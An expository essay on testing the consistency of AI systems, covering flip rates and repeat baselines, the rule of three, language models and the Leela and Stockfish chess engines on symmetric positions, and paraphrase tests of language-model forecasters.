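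Some services save the reply to a request and return it if the same request comes in again, which can make a system look more consistent than it is. A reworded question is a new request and gets a fresh answer, so the tester would blame the wording for noise that repeating the original question had failed to show. Ayyagari did not guard against this and therefore treats the measured flip rates as minimums. One remedy is to add a meaningless string to every request. *Jagged Judges* (2026) adds 64 random characters, but as a separate test, because even a random string changes the input.

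### Why the flip rate can hide a real effect

Once the tester has a repeat baseline, the next step is to subtract it from the flip rate. The remainder is much smaller than most people would expect.

Suppose that a model answers yes with probability p on one wording of a question and with probability q on another, and that separate calls are independent. The two answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the other way round:

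flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two calls with the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two calls with the second disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The mean of these two repeat baselines is

mean baseline = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate leaves

flip rate − mean baseline = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The excess is the flip rate between two wordings minus the average of their baselines, the flip rates when each wording is repeated. It equals the square of the shift in how often the model says yes, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the wording makes no difference to that rate. Squaring makes a small shift much smaller. If the model says yes 90% of the time on one wording and 80% on the other, the flip rate between them is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The baselines are 0.18 and 0.32, which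 average 0.25. A ten-point shift, which could matter a great deal to a defendant, raises the flip rate by only one percentage point.

If each call is used in only one comparison, the tester needs about 11,000 pairs for the flip rate and another 11,000 for each of the two baselines before that one-point excess is twice its standard error. Comparing the two probabilities directly takes far fewer calls. With 100 calls per wording, the estimated ten-point difference is twice its standard error.

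The tester should ask each version of the question several times, estimate the probability of each answer and compare the probabilities. Some services also report the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes", which reduces the number of calls needed. That probability is less useful when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model reaches the final word.

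If a new wording pushes every question in the same direction, a few calls on each of many questions are enough to measure the average shift. With the probabilities in the example, four calls per wording on each of 500 questions would measure it to within about two points either way. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If a new wording raises the chance of yes by 30 points on half the questions and lowers it by 30 on the other half, the average shift is zero. The flip rate still exceeds the baseline by nine points, because the squared shifts don't cancel, so it is worth calculating both the average shift and the flip rate.

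*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to any number of wordings and possible answers. If we pick two wordings at random and call the model once with each, the chance that the two answers differ is the average repeat baseline plus a term for how much the answer probabilities vary between wordings. A similar breakdown separates the effect of wording from the effect of which answer the grader sees first.

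They also warn that the second term is easy to overestimate. With only a few calls per wording, the estimates for two wordings can differ by chance even when the wording has no effect, and squaring the difference makes this chance variation look like an effect. In our example, the true value of (p − q)² is 0.01, but with four calls per wording, the squared difference between the two estimates averages 0.0725, more than seven times the true value.

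The remedy is to compare each call only with other calls, never with itself, when estimating how often repeated calls with the same wording agree. Feng and colleagues checked this by giving a model the same prompt under several labels, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per label, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. In one comparison, the correction reversed which of two graders, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 3, seemed more sensitive to wording.

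Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise, but it can also make the effect of wording larger. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time on one wording (p) and 40% of the time on another (q). At temperature 1, (p − q)² is 0.04. At temperature 0, the model would always say yes to the first wording and no to the second, so (p − q)² becomes 1.

Feng and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Qwen3.6-27B, using 40 comparisons, each with 48 wordings of the instruction. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the model became almost five times more sensitive to wording, with the corrected wording term rising from 0.011 to 0.054. The repeat baseline fell from 35% to 0.6%, and the rate at which single calls with different wordings disagreed fell from 43% to 29%. Anyone who looked only at the disagreement rate would have concluded that the model had become less sensitive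 to wording.

A tester should use the temperature at which people will run the system. Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same text, its answer may still depend on an arbitrary choice of words, and repeating the text will not reveal that.

Very noisy systems cause the opposite problem. A grader that always answers yes on one wording and no on another has an excess of 1. If coin tosses replace half of its answers, p becomes 0.75 and q becomes 0.25. The flip rate is then 0.625 and the baseline is 0.375, so the excess falls to 0.25 and the grader appears less sensitive to wording even though it has become worse.

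In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent each of 880 items to 25 model graders four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one, and compared agreement across wordings with agreement on repeats. One grader seemed less affected by wording when it ran inside agent software than when the researchers called it directly, but only because its agreement on repeats had fallen sharply, which narrowed the difference between the two rates. The researchers now decline to interpret a result if the grader agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats. That seems a sensible rule for anyone who reports only the difference.

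### When a test finds no violations

A test that finds nothing still leaves room for rare failures, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that the system breaks the rule on a fraction r of inputs and the tester tries n inputs at random. The chance of seeing no violations is (1 − r)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, we find the value of r for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

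Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no violations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 0.1% after 3,000 tests and 3% after 100. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

A failure rate of 0.1% that seems low to a tester may not seem low to a user. A system that makes a million decisions a year could break the rule in 200 of them and still have a better than even chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

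The bound applies only to the kind of input that the tester drew from. A bound based on 3,000 positions from master games doesn't cover strange endgames, where the engine may do much worse. The tests also have to be independent. If a tester writes 100 paraphrases of each of 30 questions, the 3,000 results come from only 30 questions, and the true bound could be much closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

The rule is also hard to use on a noisy system. A language model that flips its answer 5% of the time when given the same input twice would flip on about 150 of 3,000 pairs even if the irrelevant change had no effect. The rule works best for systems that always give the same output for the same input, such as a single-threaded chess engine, or for numerical scores with a tolerance wide enough to absorb the noise.

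### Six language models on rotated chess positions

The study of language models by Hu and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on which results it includes. They gave six models 500 pairs of chess positions for each type of change and asked them to evaluate each position in centipawns from White's side. The models date from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only Gemini reasoned before answering, so the results may not hold for the other five with reasoning turned on, let alone for newer models.

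The hardest change was rotating a board without pawns by 180 degrees. In the prompt, models were told to give a score such as +30,000 or −30,000 if one side could force checkmate. They could decline to score a position that they thought was illegal or were unsure about. Each pair of positions therefore had four possible outcomes: the scores were within 300 centipawns of each other (roughly the value of a knight or bishop), they were further apart, at least one was a checkmate score (above 10,000 in either direction), or at least one was missing because the model declined or the call failed.

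| Model | Within 300 | More than 300 apart | Checkmate score | No score | Mean gap in centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 | 2,531 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 | 627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 | 855 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 | 997 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 | 726 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 | 1,047 |

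Even the best model, Grok, gave ordinary scores within 300 centipawns of each other on only 53 of the 500 pairs, or 10.6%. This count may slightly understate consistency, because a model that answered +30,000 both times would have agreed with itself but been counted under checkmate scores. However, Stockfish found no forced checkmate in any of these positions when searching ten half-moves deep, so both answers would probably have been wrong.

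The mean gap covers only pairs with two ordinary scores, the first two columns of the table, so it can mislead when used alone to compare models. By that measure, GPT-5.1 looks by far the worst and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best. But GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, so its mean includes most of its failures, while Claude's mean covers only 48 pairs and leaves out the other 452.

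Leaving those pairs out made sense, because a single score of 30,000 would outweigh hundreds of ordinary gaps and a declined position has no score to subtract. But the means then cover different pairs, and comparing them as if they covered the same ones is a mistake, since a model that declined every position would have no gaps at all.

The first version of the paper made that mistake when it described an "Accuracy-Stability Paradox", in which GPT-5.1 was accurate on ordinary positions but inconsistent on rotated ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo stayed consistent. In the current version, Hu and colleagues say that the rotation means can't be compared across models and that all six failed. On the other changes, the models rank the same by stability as by accuracy against Stockfish, except in the first two places, where GPT-5.1 is the most stable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most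 accurate.

Rotating the positions raised the number that the six models declined to score from 355 to 1,367. In 818 of the rotated cases, the model's stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The models seem to have misread the board before evaluating it, which a mean gap in scores could not have shown.

Dropped pairs also affected the results for left-right reflection. Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest mean gap, 95 centipawns, about half that of the next model. But in 109 pairs, at least one position had no score, so Kimi's share of consistent pairs was 71.0%, below DeepSeek Chat's 76.0% and GPT-5.1's 73.2%. Across the whole study, 455 of Kimi's calls failed, nearly all because of the provider's limit on requests. Those failures came from the service or the experiment rather than the model's chess. A tester should repeat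 such calls later or count them separately. Hu and colleagues now recommend reporting the outcome of every query alongside any mean.

The researchers also checked whether their conclusions depended on the 300-centipawn limit by trying limits from 200 to 500 on the changes other than rotation. Gemini and Grok had the most inconsistent pairs at every limit. The order of the other four models changed with the limit, so the study can't reliably rank them.

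The researchers asked for each score only once, at temperature 0, so there is no repeat baseline for noise between calls. Their format test gives a rough idea of how large that noise could be. When GPT-5.1 was given the same position first in chess code and then in plain English, its two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other in 97.4% of pairs. Those differences include any noise as well as any effect of the format, so noise is unlikely to explain why 352 of the model's 366 scored pairs differed by more than 300 centipawns after rotation. However, the positions in the format test came from the openings of real games, and the model may be noisier on strange boards without pawns. A few repeat calls on the rotated positions would have shown whether noise could explain the differences.

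## Board symmetries and superhuman chess engines

The language models in that study often misread the board. Chess engines receive each position in an exact form and play far better than any human, but they too sometimes give very different scores to equivalent positions. Fluri and colleagues found such inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. Two other teams disagree about whether the inconsistencies in Stockfish point to real faults.

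### How the two engines score a position

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine that follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains that such an engine uses a neural network, which takes in a position and estimates the probability that each legal move will be played. It also estimates the chances that the player to move will win, draw or lose. Subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning gives a score between −1 and 1.

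The engine then searches from the current position, following one move after another until it reaches a position the network has not yet scored. The network scores it, and the engine adds the result to a running average for every position along the way. Each pass uses one search node. When the allotted nodes run out, Leela plays the move it has visited most often.

At each position on the way down, the engine follows the move with the highest value of

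Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average score found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high probability but few visits.

This formula shows how Leela can score equivalent positions differently. Suppose the network gives the winning move a probability of 20% in one position but only 1% in a mirrored copy. With c = 2 and 100 visits so far, the second term for the winning move, if still untried, is 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 4 in the original and 0.2 in the copy. Since Q never exceeds 1, the search would have tried the winning move in the original long before this point. In the copy, it may spend all its nodes on other moves.

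Stockfish examines far more positions and spends much less time on each. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes a network with one large input layer and three small layers, which let the engine examine 50 million positions a second. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 18, the engine can now exceed 500 million a second on the most powerful hardware.

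Stockfish assumes that both players choose their best moves and reports the score at the end of the resulting line, so its score can jump when the search finds or misses a single strong move. Leela averages its network's estimates over the positions it searches, so its score usually changes more gradually, but a wrong estimate can distort the score until the search has visited enough other positions to outweigh it.

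### Leela's scores at 400 nodes

Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 400 nodes per position, which they considered a good compromise between speed and superhuman strength. They turned off nearly all sources of randomness, so noise between runs was negligible. Three of their four checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. These checks involved swapping the colours, playing the only legal move, and playing the move Leela recommended. For the fourth, they rotated and reflected 200,000 generated boards without pawns or castling rights, on which both sides had the same four pieces.

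The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
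| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.5 means the estimated chance of winning has changed by 25 percentage points. Differences that large occurred on about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards and after about 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves. Most differences were much smaller. Some of these smaller differences in the recommended-move row may not be errors, because Fluri and colleagues allow a difference of 1/N, which is 0.05 with 20 half-moves left.

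The board-transformation figures also look worse than they would if each test compared only two boards, because the researchers applied seven transformations to each board and recorded the largest difference. If seven independent comparisons each failed 3.2% of the time, at least one would fail on 20.2% of boards. The real comparisons were not independent, so 3.2% is not an estimate of the rate for a single pair, but the calculation shows how much recording only the largest difference can raise a failure rate.

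Leela did best on the colour swap, probably because of how the engine prepares its input. In *Input planes for neural network*, Balaz (2020) asked on Leela's forum whether the engine turns the board round for Black. Another user replied that the networks always train from White's perspective and that the engine switches things when Black is to move. A position and its colour-swapped version should therefore reach the network as the same input. Because the programmers built in this equivalence, the low failure rate doesn't show that the network has learned it. They did not build in the rotations, which are valid only on boards that almost never occur in real games.

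In two extreme published examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated winning chances of the player to move by up to 69%. In another example, from a master game, the failure affected Leela's choice of move. Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. Once the rook was on e8, Leela's estimate fell to 0%.

A drop this large could have come from a bad estimate or a bad recommendation. Here the recommendation was bad. The move, which Fluri and colleagues call a blunder, gives White an opportunity to checkmate, so a player who followed the engine's advice could have lost at once.

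### The effect of more search

The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of nodes to see whether stronger versions of Leela were more consistent. With one node, the engine relies on the network's estimate without looking ahead.

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
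| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

A little search corrects most of the network's large errors. The first 100 nodes cut the share of differences above 0.25 from 11.2% to 0.5%. Progress is slower after that, and an eightfold increase in search, from 400 nodes to 3,200, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference.

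Except at the lowest node counts, the number of failures plotted against the number of nodes is almost a straight line on logarithmic scales. Each doubling of the nodes therefore removes about the same proportion of the remaining failures, roughly 31% of the differences above 0.05 and 47% of those above 0.25. If the trend continued, a tenfold cut in failures would take nearly 80 times as many nodes at the 0.05 threshold and about 13 times as many at the 0.25 threshold.

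### Was Leela superhuman in these tests?

When the researchers discussed their results online, a chess player objected that 400 nodes was too few to call the engine superhuman. Leela competes with the best engines in computer tournaments, but it searches for much longer there. The critic thought that with only 400 nodes it might play anywhere from strong amateur to grandmaster level. If so, the researchers had found only that a weakened engine makes mistakes.

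The researchers replied with evidence from *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a comparison by a hobbyist who had once written a chess engine. It estimates the engines' strength in Elo, the rating system that chess players use. The hobbyist linked engine ratings to human ones through Fruit, an older engine rated 2830 on a list calibrated in hundreds of matches between computers and people. Leela (Lc0) was rated above 2200 with a single node, strong enough to challenge a human master, and around 3000 with 100 nodes, higher than Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882.

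The link to human ratings is indirect, so these numbers are rough. But the researchers gave Leela four times as many nodes as the version rated around 3000, and more search makes the engine stronger. They also said that, according to some of Leela's contributors, recent versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. After talking privately with one of the researchers, the critic added a note to the original comment, conceding that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with several hundred to 1,600 nodes, though probably not with one.

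That settled the question of strength, but the critic had also run their own copy of Leela on one of the published examples, a mirrored pair. It found the winning rook move in both positions after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The researchers answered that a particular failure need not carry over from one version of the engine to another. Even if it did, the longer search would only confirm that Leela had misjudged one of the positions at 400 nodes. An engine can beat every human over a long match and still be badly wrong about a few positions in every 10,000. But a user who can spare a few seconds has little reason to rely on the 400-node score.

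### Stockfish at the same strength

Fluri and colleagues ran the same four checks on Stockfish 15.1. To match its strength to Leela's, they had the two engines play at least 1,000 games and adjusted Stockfish's node limit until the result was roughly even. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with its neural network and about 4.1 million with its older "classical" formula, which human experts wrote by hand.

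The researchers also ran the classical version with only 81,000 nodes, which made it much weaker. They converted Stockfish's centipawn scores to Leela's scale, and the table gives the share of positions on which the scores differed by more than 0.25.

| Check | Neural network, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 4.1 million nodes | Classical, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
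| Colour swap | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformations | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

The neural-network version and the classical version with 4.1 million nodes were equally strong, but the classical version was more consistent on all four checks. An engine's results in games therefore don't determine how consistent its scores are. The last column suggests that the classical version was more consistent because of the extra search rather than the formula, because with the same number of nodes as the neural-network version, it was about as consistent on two checks and less consistent on the other two. Fluri and colleagues call this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more than the quality of the evaluation.

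These percentages are far higher than Leela's, but they don't show that Stockfish is less consistent. The researchers say that the two engines' figures can't be compared directly, because Leela gives a score of exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's conversion reaches those values as soon as one side's advantage is large enough. This stretches the differences between Stockfish's scores.

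### The dispute over Stockfish

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, built an automatic tool and used it to test Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions, at a search depth of ten half-moves. Their relations included swapping the colours, reflecting the board left to right, reflecting it diagonally when there were no pawns, and replacing a piece with a stronger one. Stockfish violated every relation on some positions. They concluded that their method could identify problems in the best chess engine available, and showed that the tool also worked on Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

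Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same code, positions and depth, and got nearly the same results. But they doubted that these conditions closely reflected how people use Stockfish. The search depth was ten half-moves, which is only five moves by each player. The positions included endgames, checkmate puzzles and random arrangements of pieces, and only about 600 came from real games. All four titled players they interviewed said that a depth of 10 was not enough. One tried to reach at least 30 when analysing games, and another's computer could reach that depth in a few seconds.

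They therefore varied the depth, the positions and the version of Stockfish. They expected a deeper search to reduce the violations. On the original positions, however, the violation rate for the colour swap was higher at depths of 15 and 20 than at depth 10, by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the tolerances they tried. The rate for left-right reflection fell by only 1.9 points.

Restricting the test to the 600 real positions did not lower the average rate at depth 10 either, though large gaps became much rarer. With the loosest tolerances, the colour-swap violation rate fell from about 10% to about 1%. Combining real positions with a deeper search did bring a clear improvement. At depth 20, the colour-swap rate on real positions was 7.7 points lower on average.

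A follow-up test used 21,000 new positions from games on Lichess, a free chess website, by players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, left-right reflection produced violations in 3.4% of cases on average across the tolerances. The rate varied widely with the tolerance and was close to zero when the tolerance allowed gaps of more than 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results to version 15, with somewhat fewer violations.

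The result depends on search depth even for the position from Carlsen's game, which Stockfish scored at +0.66 and its twin at −2.17. With the medium tolerance, the pair passed at every depth from 12 to 19, failed at 20, 22 and 24, and passed at 21, 23 and every depth from 25 to 30. The gap at depth 20 was a pawn and a half, but a tester who stopped at 19 would have found nothing wrong.

Martin and colleagues claim that every position has a depth beyond which the violations stop. They gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions and found no exceptions, though by the rule of three this is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The claim must be true in principle, because a search to the end of every possible game would give both versions of a position their true value. But no engine can search that far from a middlegame position. In practice, a tester sees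 only that the scores have agreed for the last few depths, and the Carlsen pair agreed for eight depths in a row before it failed again.

The results from Fluri and colleagues also make it harder to blame the violations on strange positions and weak search. Their colour-swap test used 400,000 positions from master games and a version of Stockfish as strong as a superhuman Leela, yet 4.7% of the scores differed by more than 0.25. The stretched scale accounts for some of these differences. The figure can't be compared with Martin and colleagues' 3.4%, because one study limited the number of nodes and the other limited the depth. But both studies found differences on realistic positions, using searches that many players would consider adequate.

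### How the order of moves changes a score

Méndez and colleagues suspected that the differences arose because Stockfish examined moves in a different order after the board changed, but they did not test this. Martin and colleagues confirmed much of this explanation by modifying Stockfish's code.

The engine begins by listing the legal moves. It has no information yet about which are good, so their order depends on arbitrary details such as how the program numbers the squares. Reflecting the board left to right puts each piece on a square with a different number. A pawn move from c3 to c4 becomes a move from f3 to f4, and it may come before another pawn's move in one list and after it in the other. The engine therefore explores equivalent moves in a different order in the two positions.

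The engine saves time by skipping moves that can't affect the result. Suppose White can choose between moves A and B. The engine examines A fully and scores it +0.5. The first Black reply it tries against B holds White to +0.2. Black may have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine skips Black's other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two limits the engine tracks, alpha and beta, which are the best scores each player can already guarantee.

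This pruning doesn't change the score by itself. If the engine had started with B, it would have examined more replies but still chosen A at +0.5. As long as the engine searches every remaining line to the same depth and scores the final positions in the same way, the order affects only how long the search takes.

Stockfish also uses shortcuts that can go wrong. It searches moves that come late in its list less deeply, because the good ones usually come early. It also uses what it has found in one part of the search to decide what to examine in another. Suppose that in two equivalent positions, White can sacrifice a bishop and win a queen seven half-moves later. If the sacrifice comes early in the list for one position, the engine may search all seven half-moves and find that White wins the queen. If it comes late in the list for the other, the engine may search only five, find that White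 has lost a bishop, and drop the move. The two scores will then differ by several pawns.

Stockfish repeats the search one half-move deeper at a time and uses the earlier results to improve the order in which it tries moves. At a greater depth, even the shortened search will reach the captured queen, and the two scores will agree again. But the deeper search may find another sacrifice in only one of the two positions. This could explain why the Carlsen pair went back and forth between passing and failing.

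To test whether move order explained the differences in score between a position and its reflection, Martin and colleagues made two versions of Stockfish. The first, run on the original position, sorted the legal moves by a fixed code. The second, run on the reflected copy, converted each move to its counterpart in the original before sorting, so that if c3 to c4 came first in the original, f3 to f4 came first in the copy. If a pair's scores had differed before and were now exactly equal, they attributed the difference to move order.

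| Positions | Depth | Colour swap: differences explained | Left-right reflection: differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Lichess, no castling | 10 | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Lichess, no castling | 20 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

For random positions at depth 10, the evidence that move order causes Stockfish's inconsistent scores is very convincing. Putting the moves in the same order made the scores exactly equal, which would not have happened if Stockfish's evaluation had treated the two versions of a position differently. The search alone must therefore have caused the difference. Leela, by contrast, gives inconsistent scores most often when it uses only its network and does no search.

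At depth 20, matching the order removed only about a tenth of the differences on random positions and a twentieth on Lichess positions. Exact equality is a strict standard for such a long search. If a remaining gap of less than 0.4 of a pawn also counts as explained, the share rises to about half on both kinds of position. This is not enough to conclude that move order accounts for most of the differences at the depths people use. One possible reason is that a longer search relies more on results stored earlier in the search, and the modified versions controlled only the order in which the engine first lists the moves.

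Some of the largest gaps at depth 20 involve checkmate. In more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions, the engine found a forced checkmate in one version but not the other. Matching the move order brought the scores to within 0.4 of each other in about 45% of these cases for random positions and 60% for Lichess positions. Martin and colleagues could not explain the rest, but in a sample they checked by hand, one side usually seemed to be winning easily anyway. These checkmate mismatches may also partly explain why a deeper search increased the colour-swap violations on the original positions, which included many checkmate puzzles. A deeper search finds more checkmates, and it can find one in the original position before finding the same one in the twin.

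### Wrong scores, defects and losing moves

Martin and colleagues conclude that metamorphic testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. They call the differences a feature because any search that can't examine everything has to choose an order, and at the start one order is as good as another. The maintainers could make the order the same for equivalent positions, but Martin and colleagues expect this would slow the engine without improving its play.

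Such a patch might not even make the scores more accurate. If Stockfish had used the same order for both versions of the Carlsen position, both scores might have favoured White by 0.66 in the original's terms, or both by 2.17. The violation would have disappeared, but the shared score could still have been wrong. The error comes from a search that missed something, and the different order only made it visible. This is a good reason to leave the patch out and to treat the violation as evidence that a score may be wrong.

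Two unequal scores for equivalent positions can't both be right, regardless of what the code analysis found. Martin and colleagues call the violations at depth 10 "false violations", which is misleading for the larger ones. A gap of 10 centipawns is harmless and can fairly be called a false alarm, but a gap of 151 centipawns shows a real error in at least one of the scores, even if the program did exactly what its developers intended.

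A violation of an exact relation shows that the engine's score is inaccurate, but not that the program has a defect worth repairing or that the engine has chosen a losing move. Much of the disagreement goes away if we treat these as three separate questions.

Stockfish's maintainers judge a change mainly by whether it wins games. Their announcement of version 18 reports that it gained up to 46 Elo points against version 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. By that standard, removing harmless differences is a bad change if it slows the search. But the developers do repair rare faults, and the same release fixed what they call a particularly rare issue involving repeated positions, en passant captures and pinned pieces. A test that exposed a mistake in how the program handles the rules would therefore be useful to them even if the mistake hardly ever affected a game. None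 of the Stockfish violations that Martin and colleagues traced was of this kind.

The score itself matters to a player who is preparing an opening or studying a game, because a slight edge and a winning advantage could lead to quite different decisions about whether to play the opening. One player Martin and colleagues interviewed said that the engine on a popular chess website searches to a depth of 18. The Carlsen pair still failed at a depth of 24. Such failures are a problem for the player even though the program has no bug.

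An inaccurate score does not always lead to a bad move. An engine that finds no forced checkmate in a position and scores it at +12, but finds checkmate in nine in its twin, will probably win both. Two engines can also give very different scores and still choose the same move, because the choice depends on how the moves compare. Conversely, a tiny change in the scores can switch an engine between two equally good moves, which would look like an inconsistency but would not weaken its play.

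Two unequal scores therefore aren't enough to show that a move loses. The fall from 68% to 0% drew the researchers' attention to Leela's rook move to e8, and White's chance to checkmate showed that the move was a mistake. For the mirrored position, the critic's 12,000-node search provided similar evidence by finding the winning move in both versions. Chess testers can often check a suspicious score this way because a longer search or a forced checkmate is better evidence than the score itself.

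## Rewording and reordering the input to language models

When a language model gives two different forecasts of the same event or two different verdicts on the same pair of essays, testers usually have no check like the longer search that can often settle a doubtful chess score. They can still count how often the answer changes and compare that with the repeat baseline. Most tests change the wording of the input, the order of its parts or its layout, which here includes formatting, spelling and added irrelevant sentences.

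### Forecasts of the same event in different words

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues took 104 questions about future events and had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each. The violation was the largest gap between any two forecasts of the same event:

violation = max |Pr(Aᵢ) − Pr(Aⱼ)|

Here Aᵢ is the event as version i describes it. If the lowest forecast is 30% and the highest is 52%, the violation is 0.22.

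The violation exceeded 0.2 on 12.5% of the questions for GPT-4 and on 30.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. To measure the noise, the researchers also asked the identical question four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the violations above 0.2, so the wording caused most of them.

This measure treats a change from 50% to 60% like a change from 1% to 11%, although the second makes the event eleven times as likely. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* therefore gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%. It counts a pair as a failure if the two forecasts are more inconsistent than 50% and 60% would be. By that standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed on 53% to 61% of paraphrased pairs, depending on the questions and the exact measure. This threshold is much stricter than a gap of 0.2, so the result doesn't show that o1-mini was worse than GPT-4.

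Forecasting systems have since become much more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best now compete with expert human forecasters but still contradict themselves. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it for the probabilities of events and of their negations. Each pair of probabilities should sum to one, but the mean squared error was 0.047, equivalent to missing by about 22 percentage points on every pair. Some of this error may come from the searches rather than the wording, because the system searched separately for each question.

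The newest models do better on a related test. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checks forecasts against the law of total probability:

Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) × Pr(not B)

A model's direct estimate of A should equal the figure calculated from its other answers. The two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The same study separates inconsistency that varies with the wording from inconsistency that persists across wordings. It measures both in log-odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. A GLM model and a Gemini model had the same average inconsistency, 0.26, and rewording affected them about equally. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, which is compatible with zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over several wordings may therefore remove most of GLM's inconsistency,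 but Gemini's would remain.

Neither of these studies repeated the 2023 paraphrase test, but a third suggests how much forecasts might vary by chance in such a test. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 answered 50 prediction-market questions five times each. The standard deviation of its forecasts averaged 4.1 percentage points per question. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of four repeated forecasts on a typical question would differ by about 8 points on average. A 20-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts across four wordings would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, except on the few questions where the forecasts varied much more.

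### Reworded questions with known answers

If the tester knows the right answer, a rewording test can also show whether a change helped or hurt. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on questions of fact and mathematics. The newest were from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families, so the results are already somewhat dated. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original and used two automatic checks to confirm that the meaning had not changed. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs of original and reworded questions and judged that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning, depending on the dataset.

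Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. But for some combinations of model and dataset, the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets received conflicting answers.

The researchers suspect that the models have the knowledge but don't retrieve it reliably, because the models often answered at least one version correctly. That is plausible, but a model that is partly guessing will also get some versions right if it has enough attempts. The researchers used deterministic settings to exclude random variation. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal tests showed that such settings don't make cloud-based models fully repeatable, so random variation may also explain some of the conflicts.

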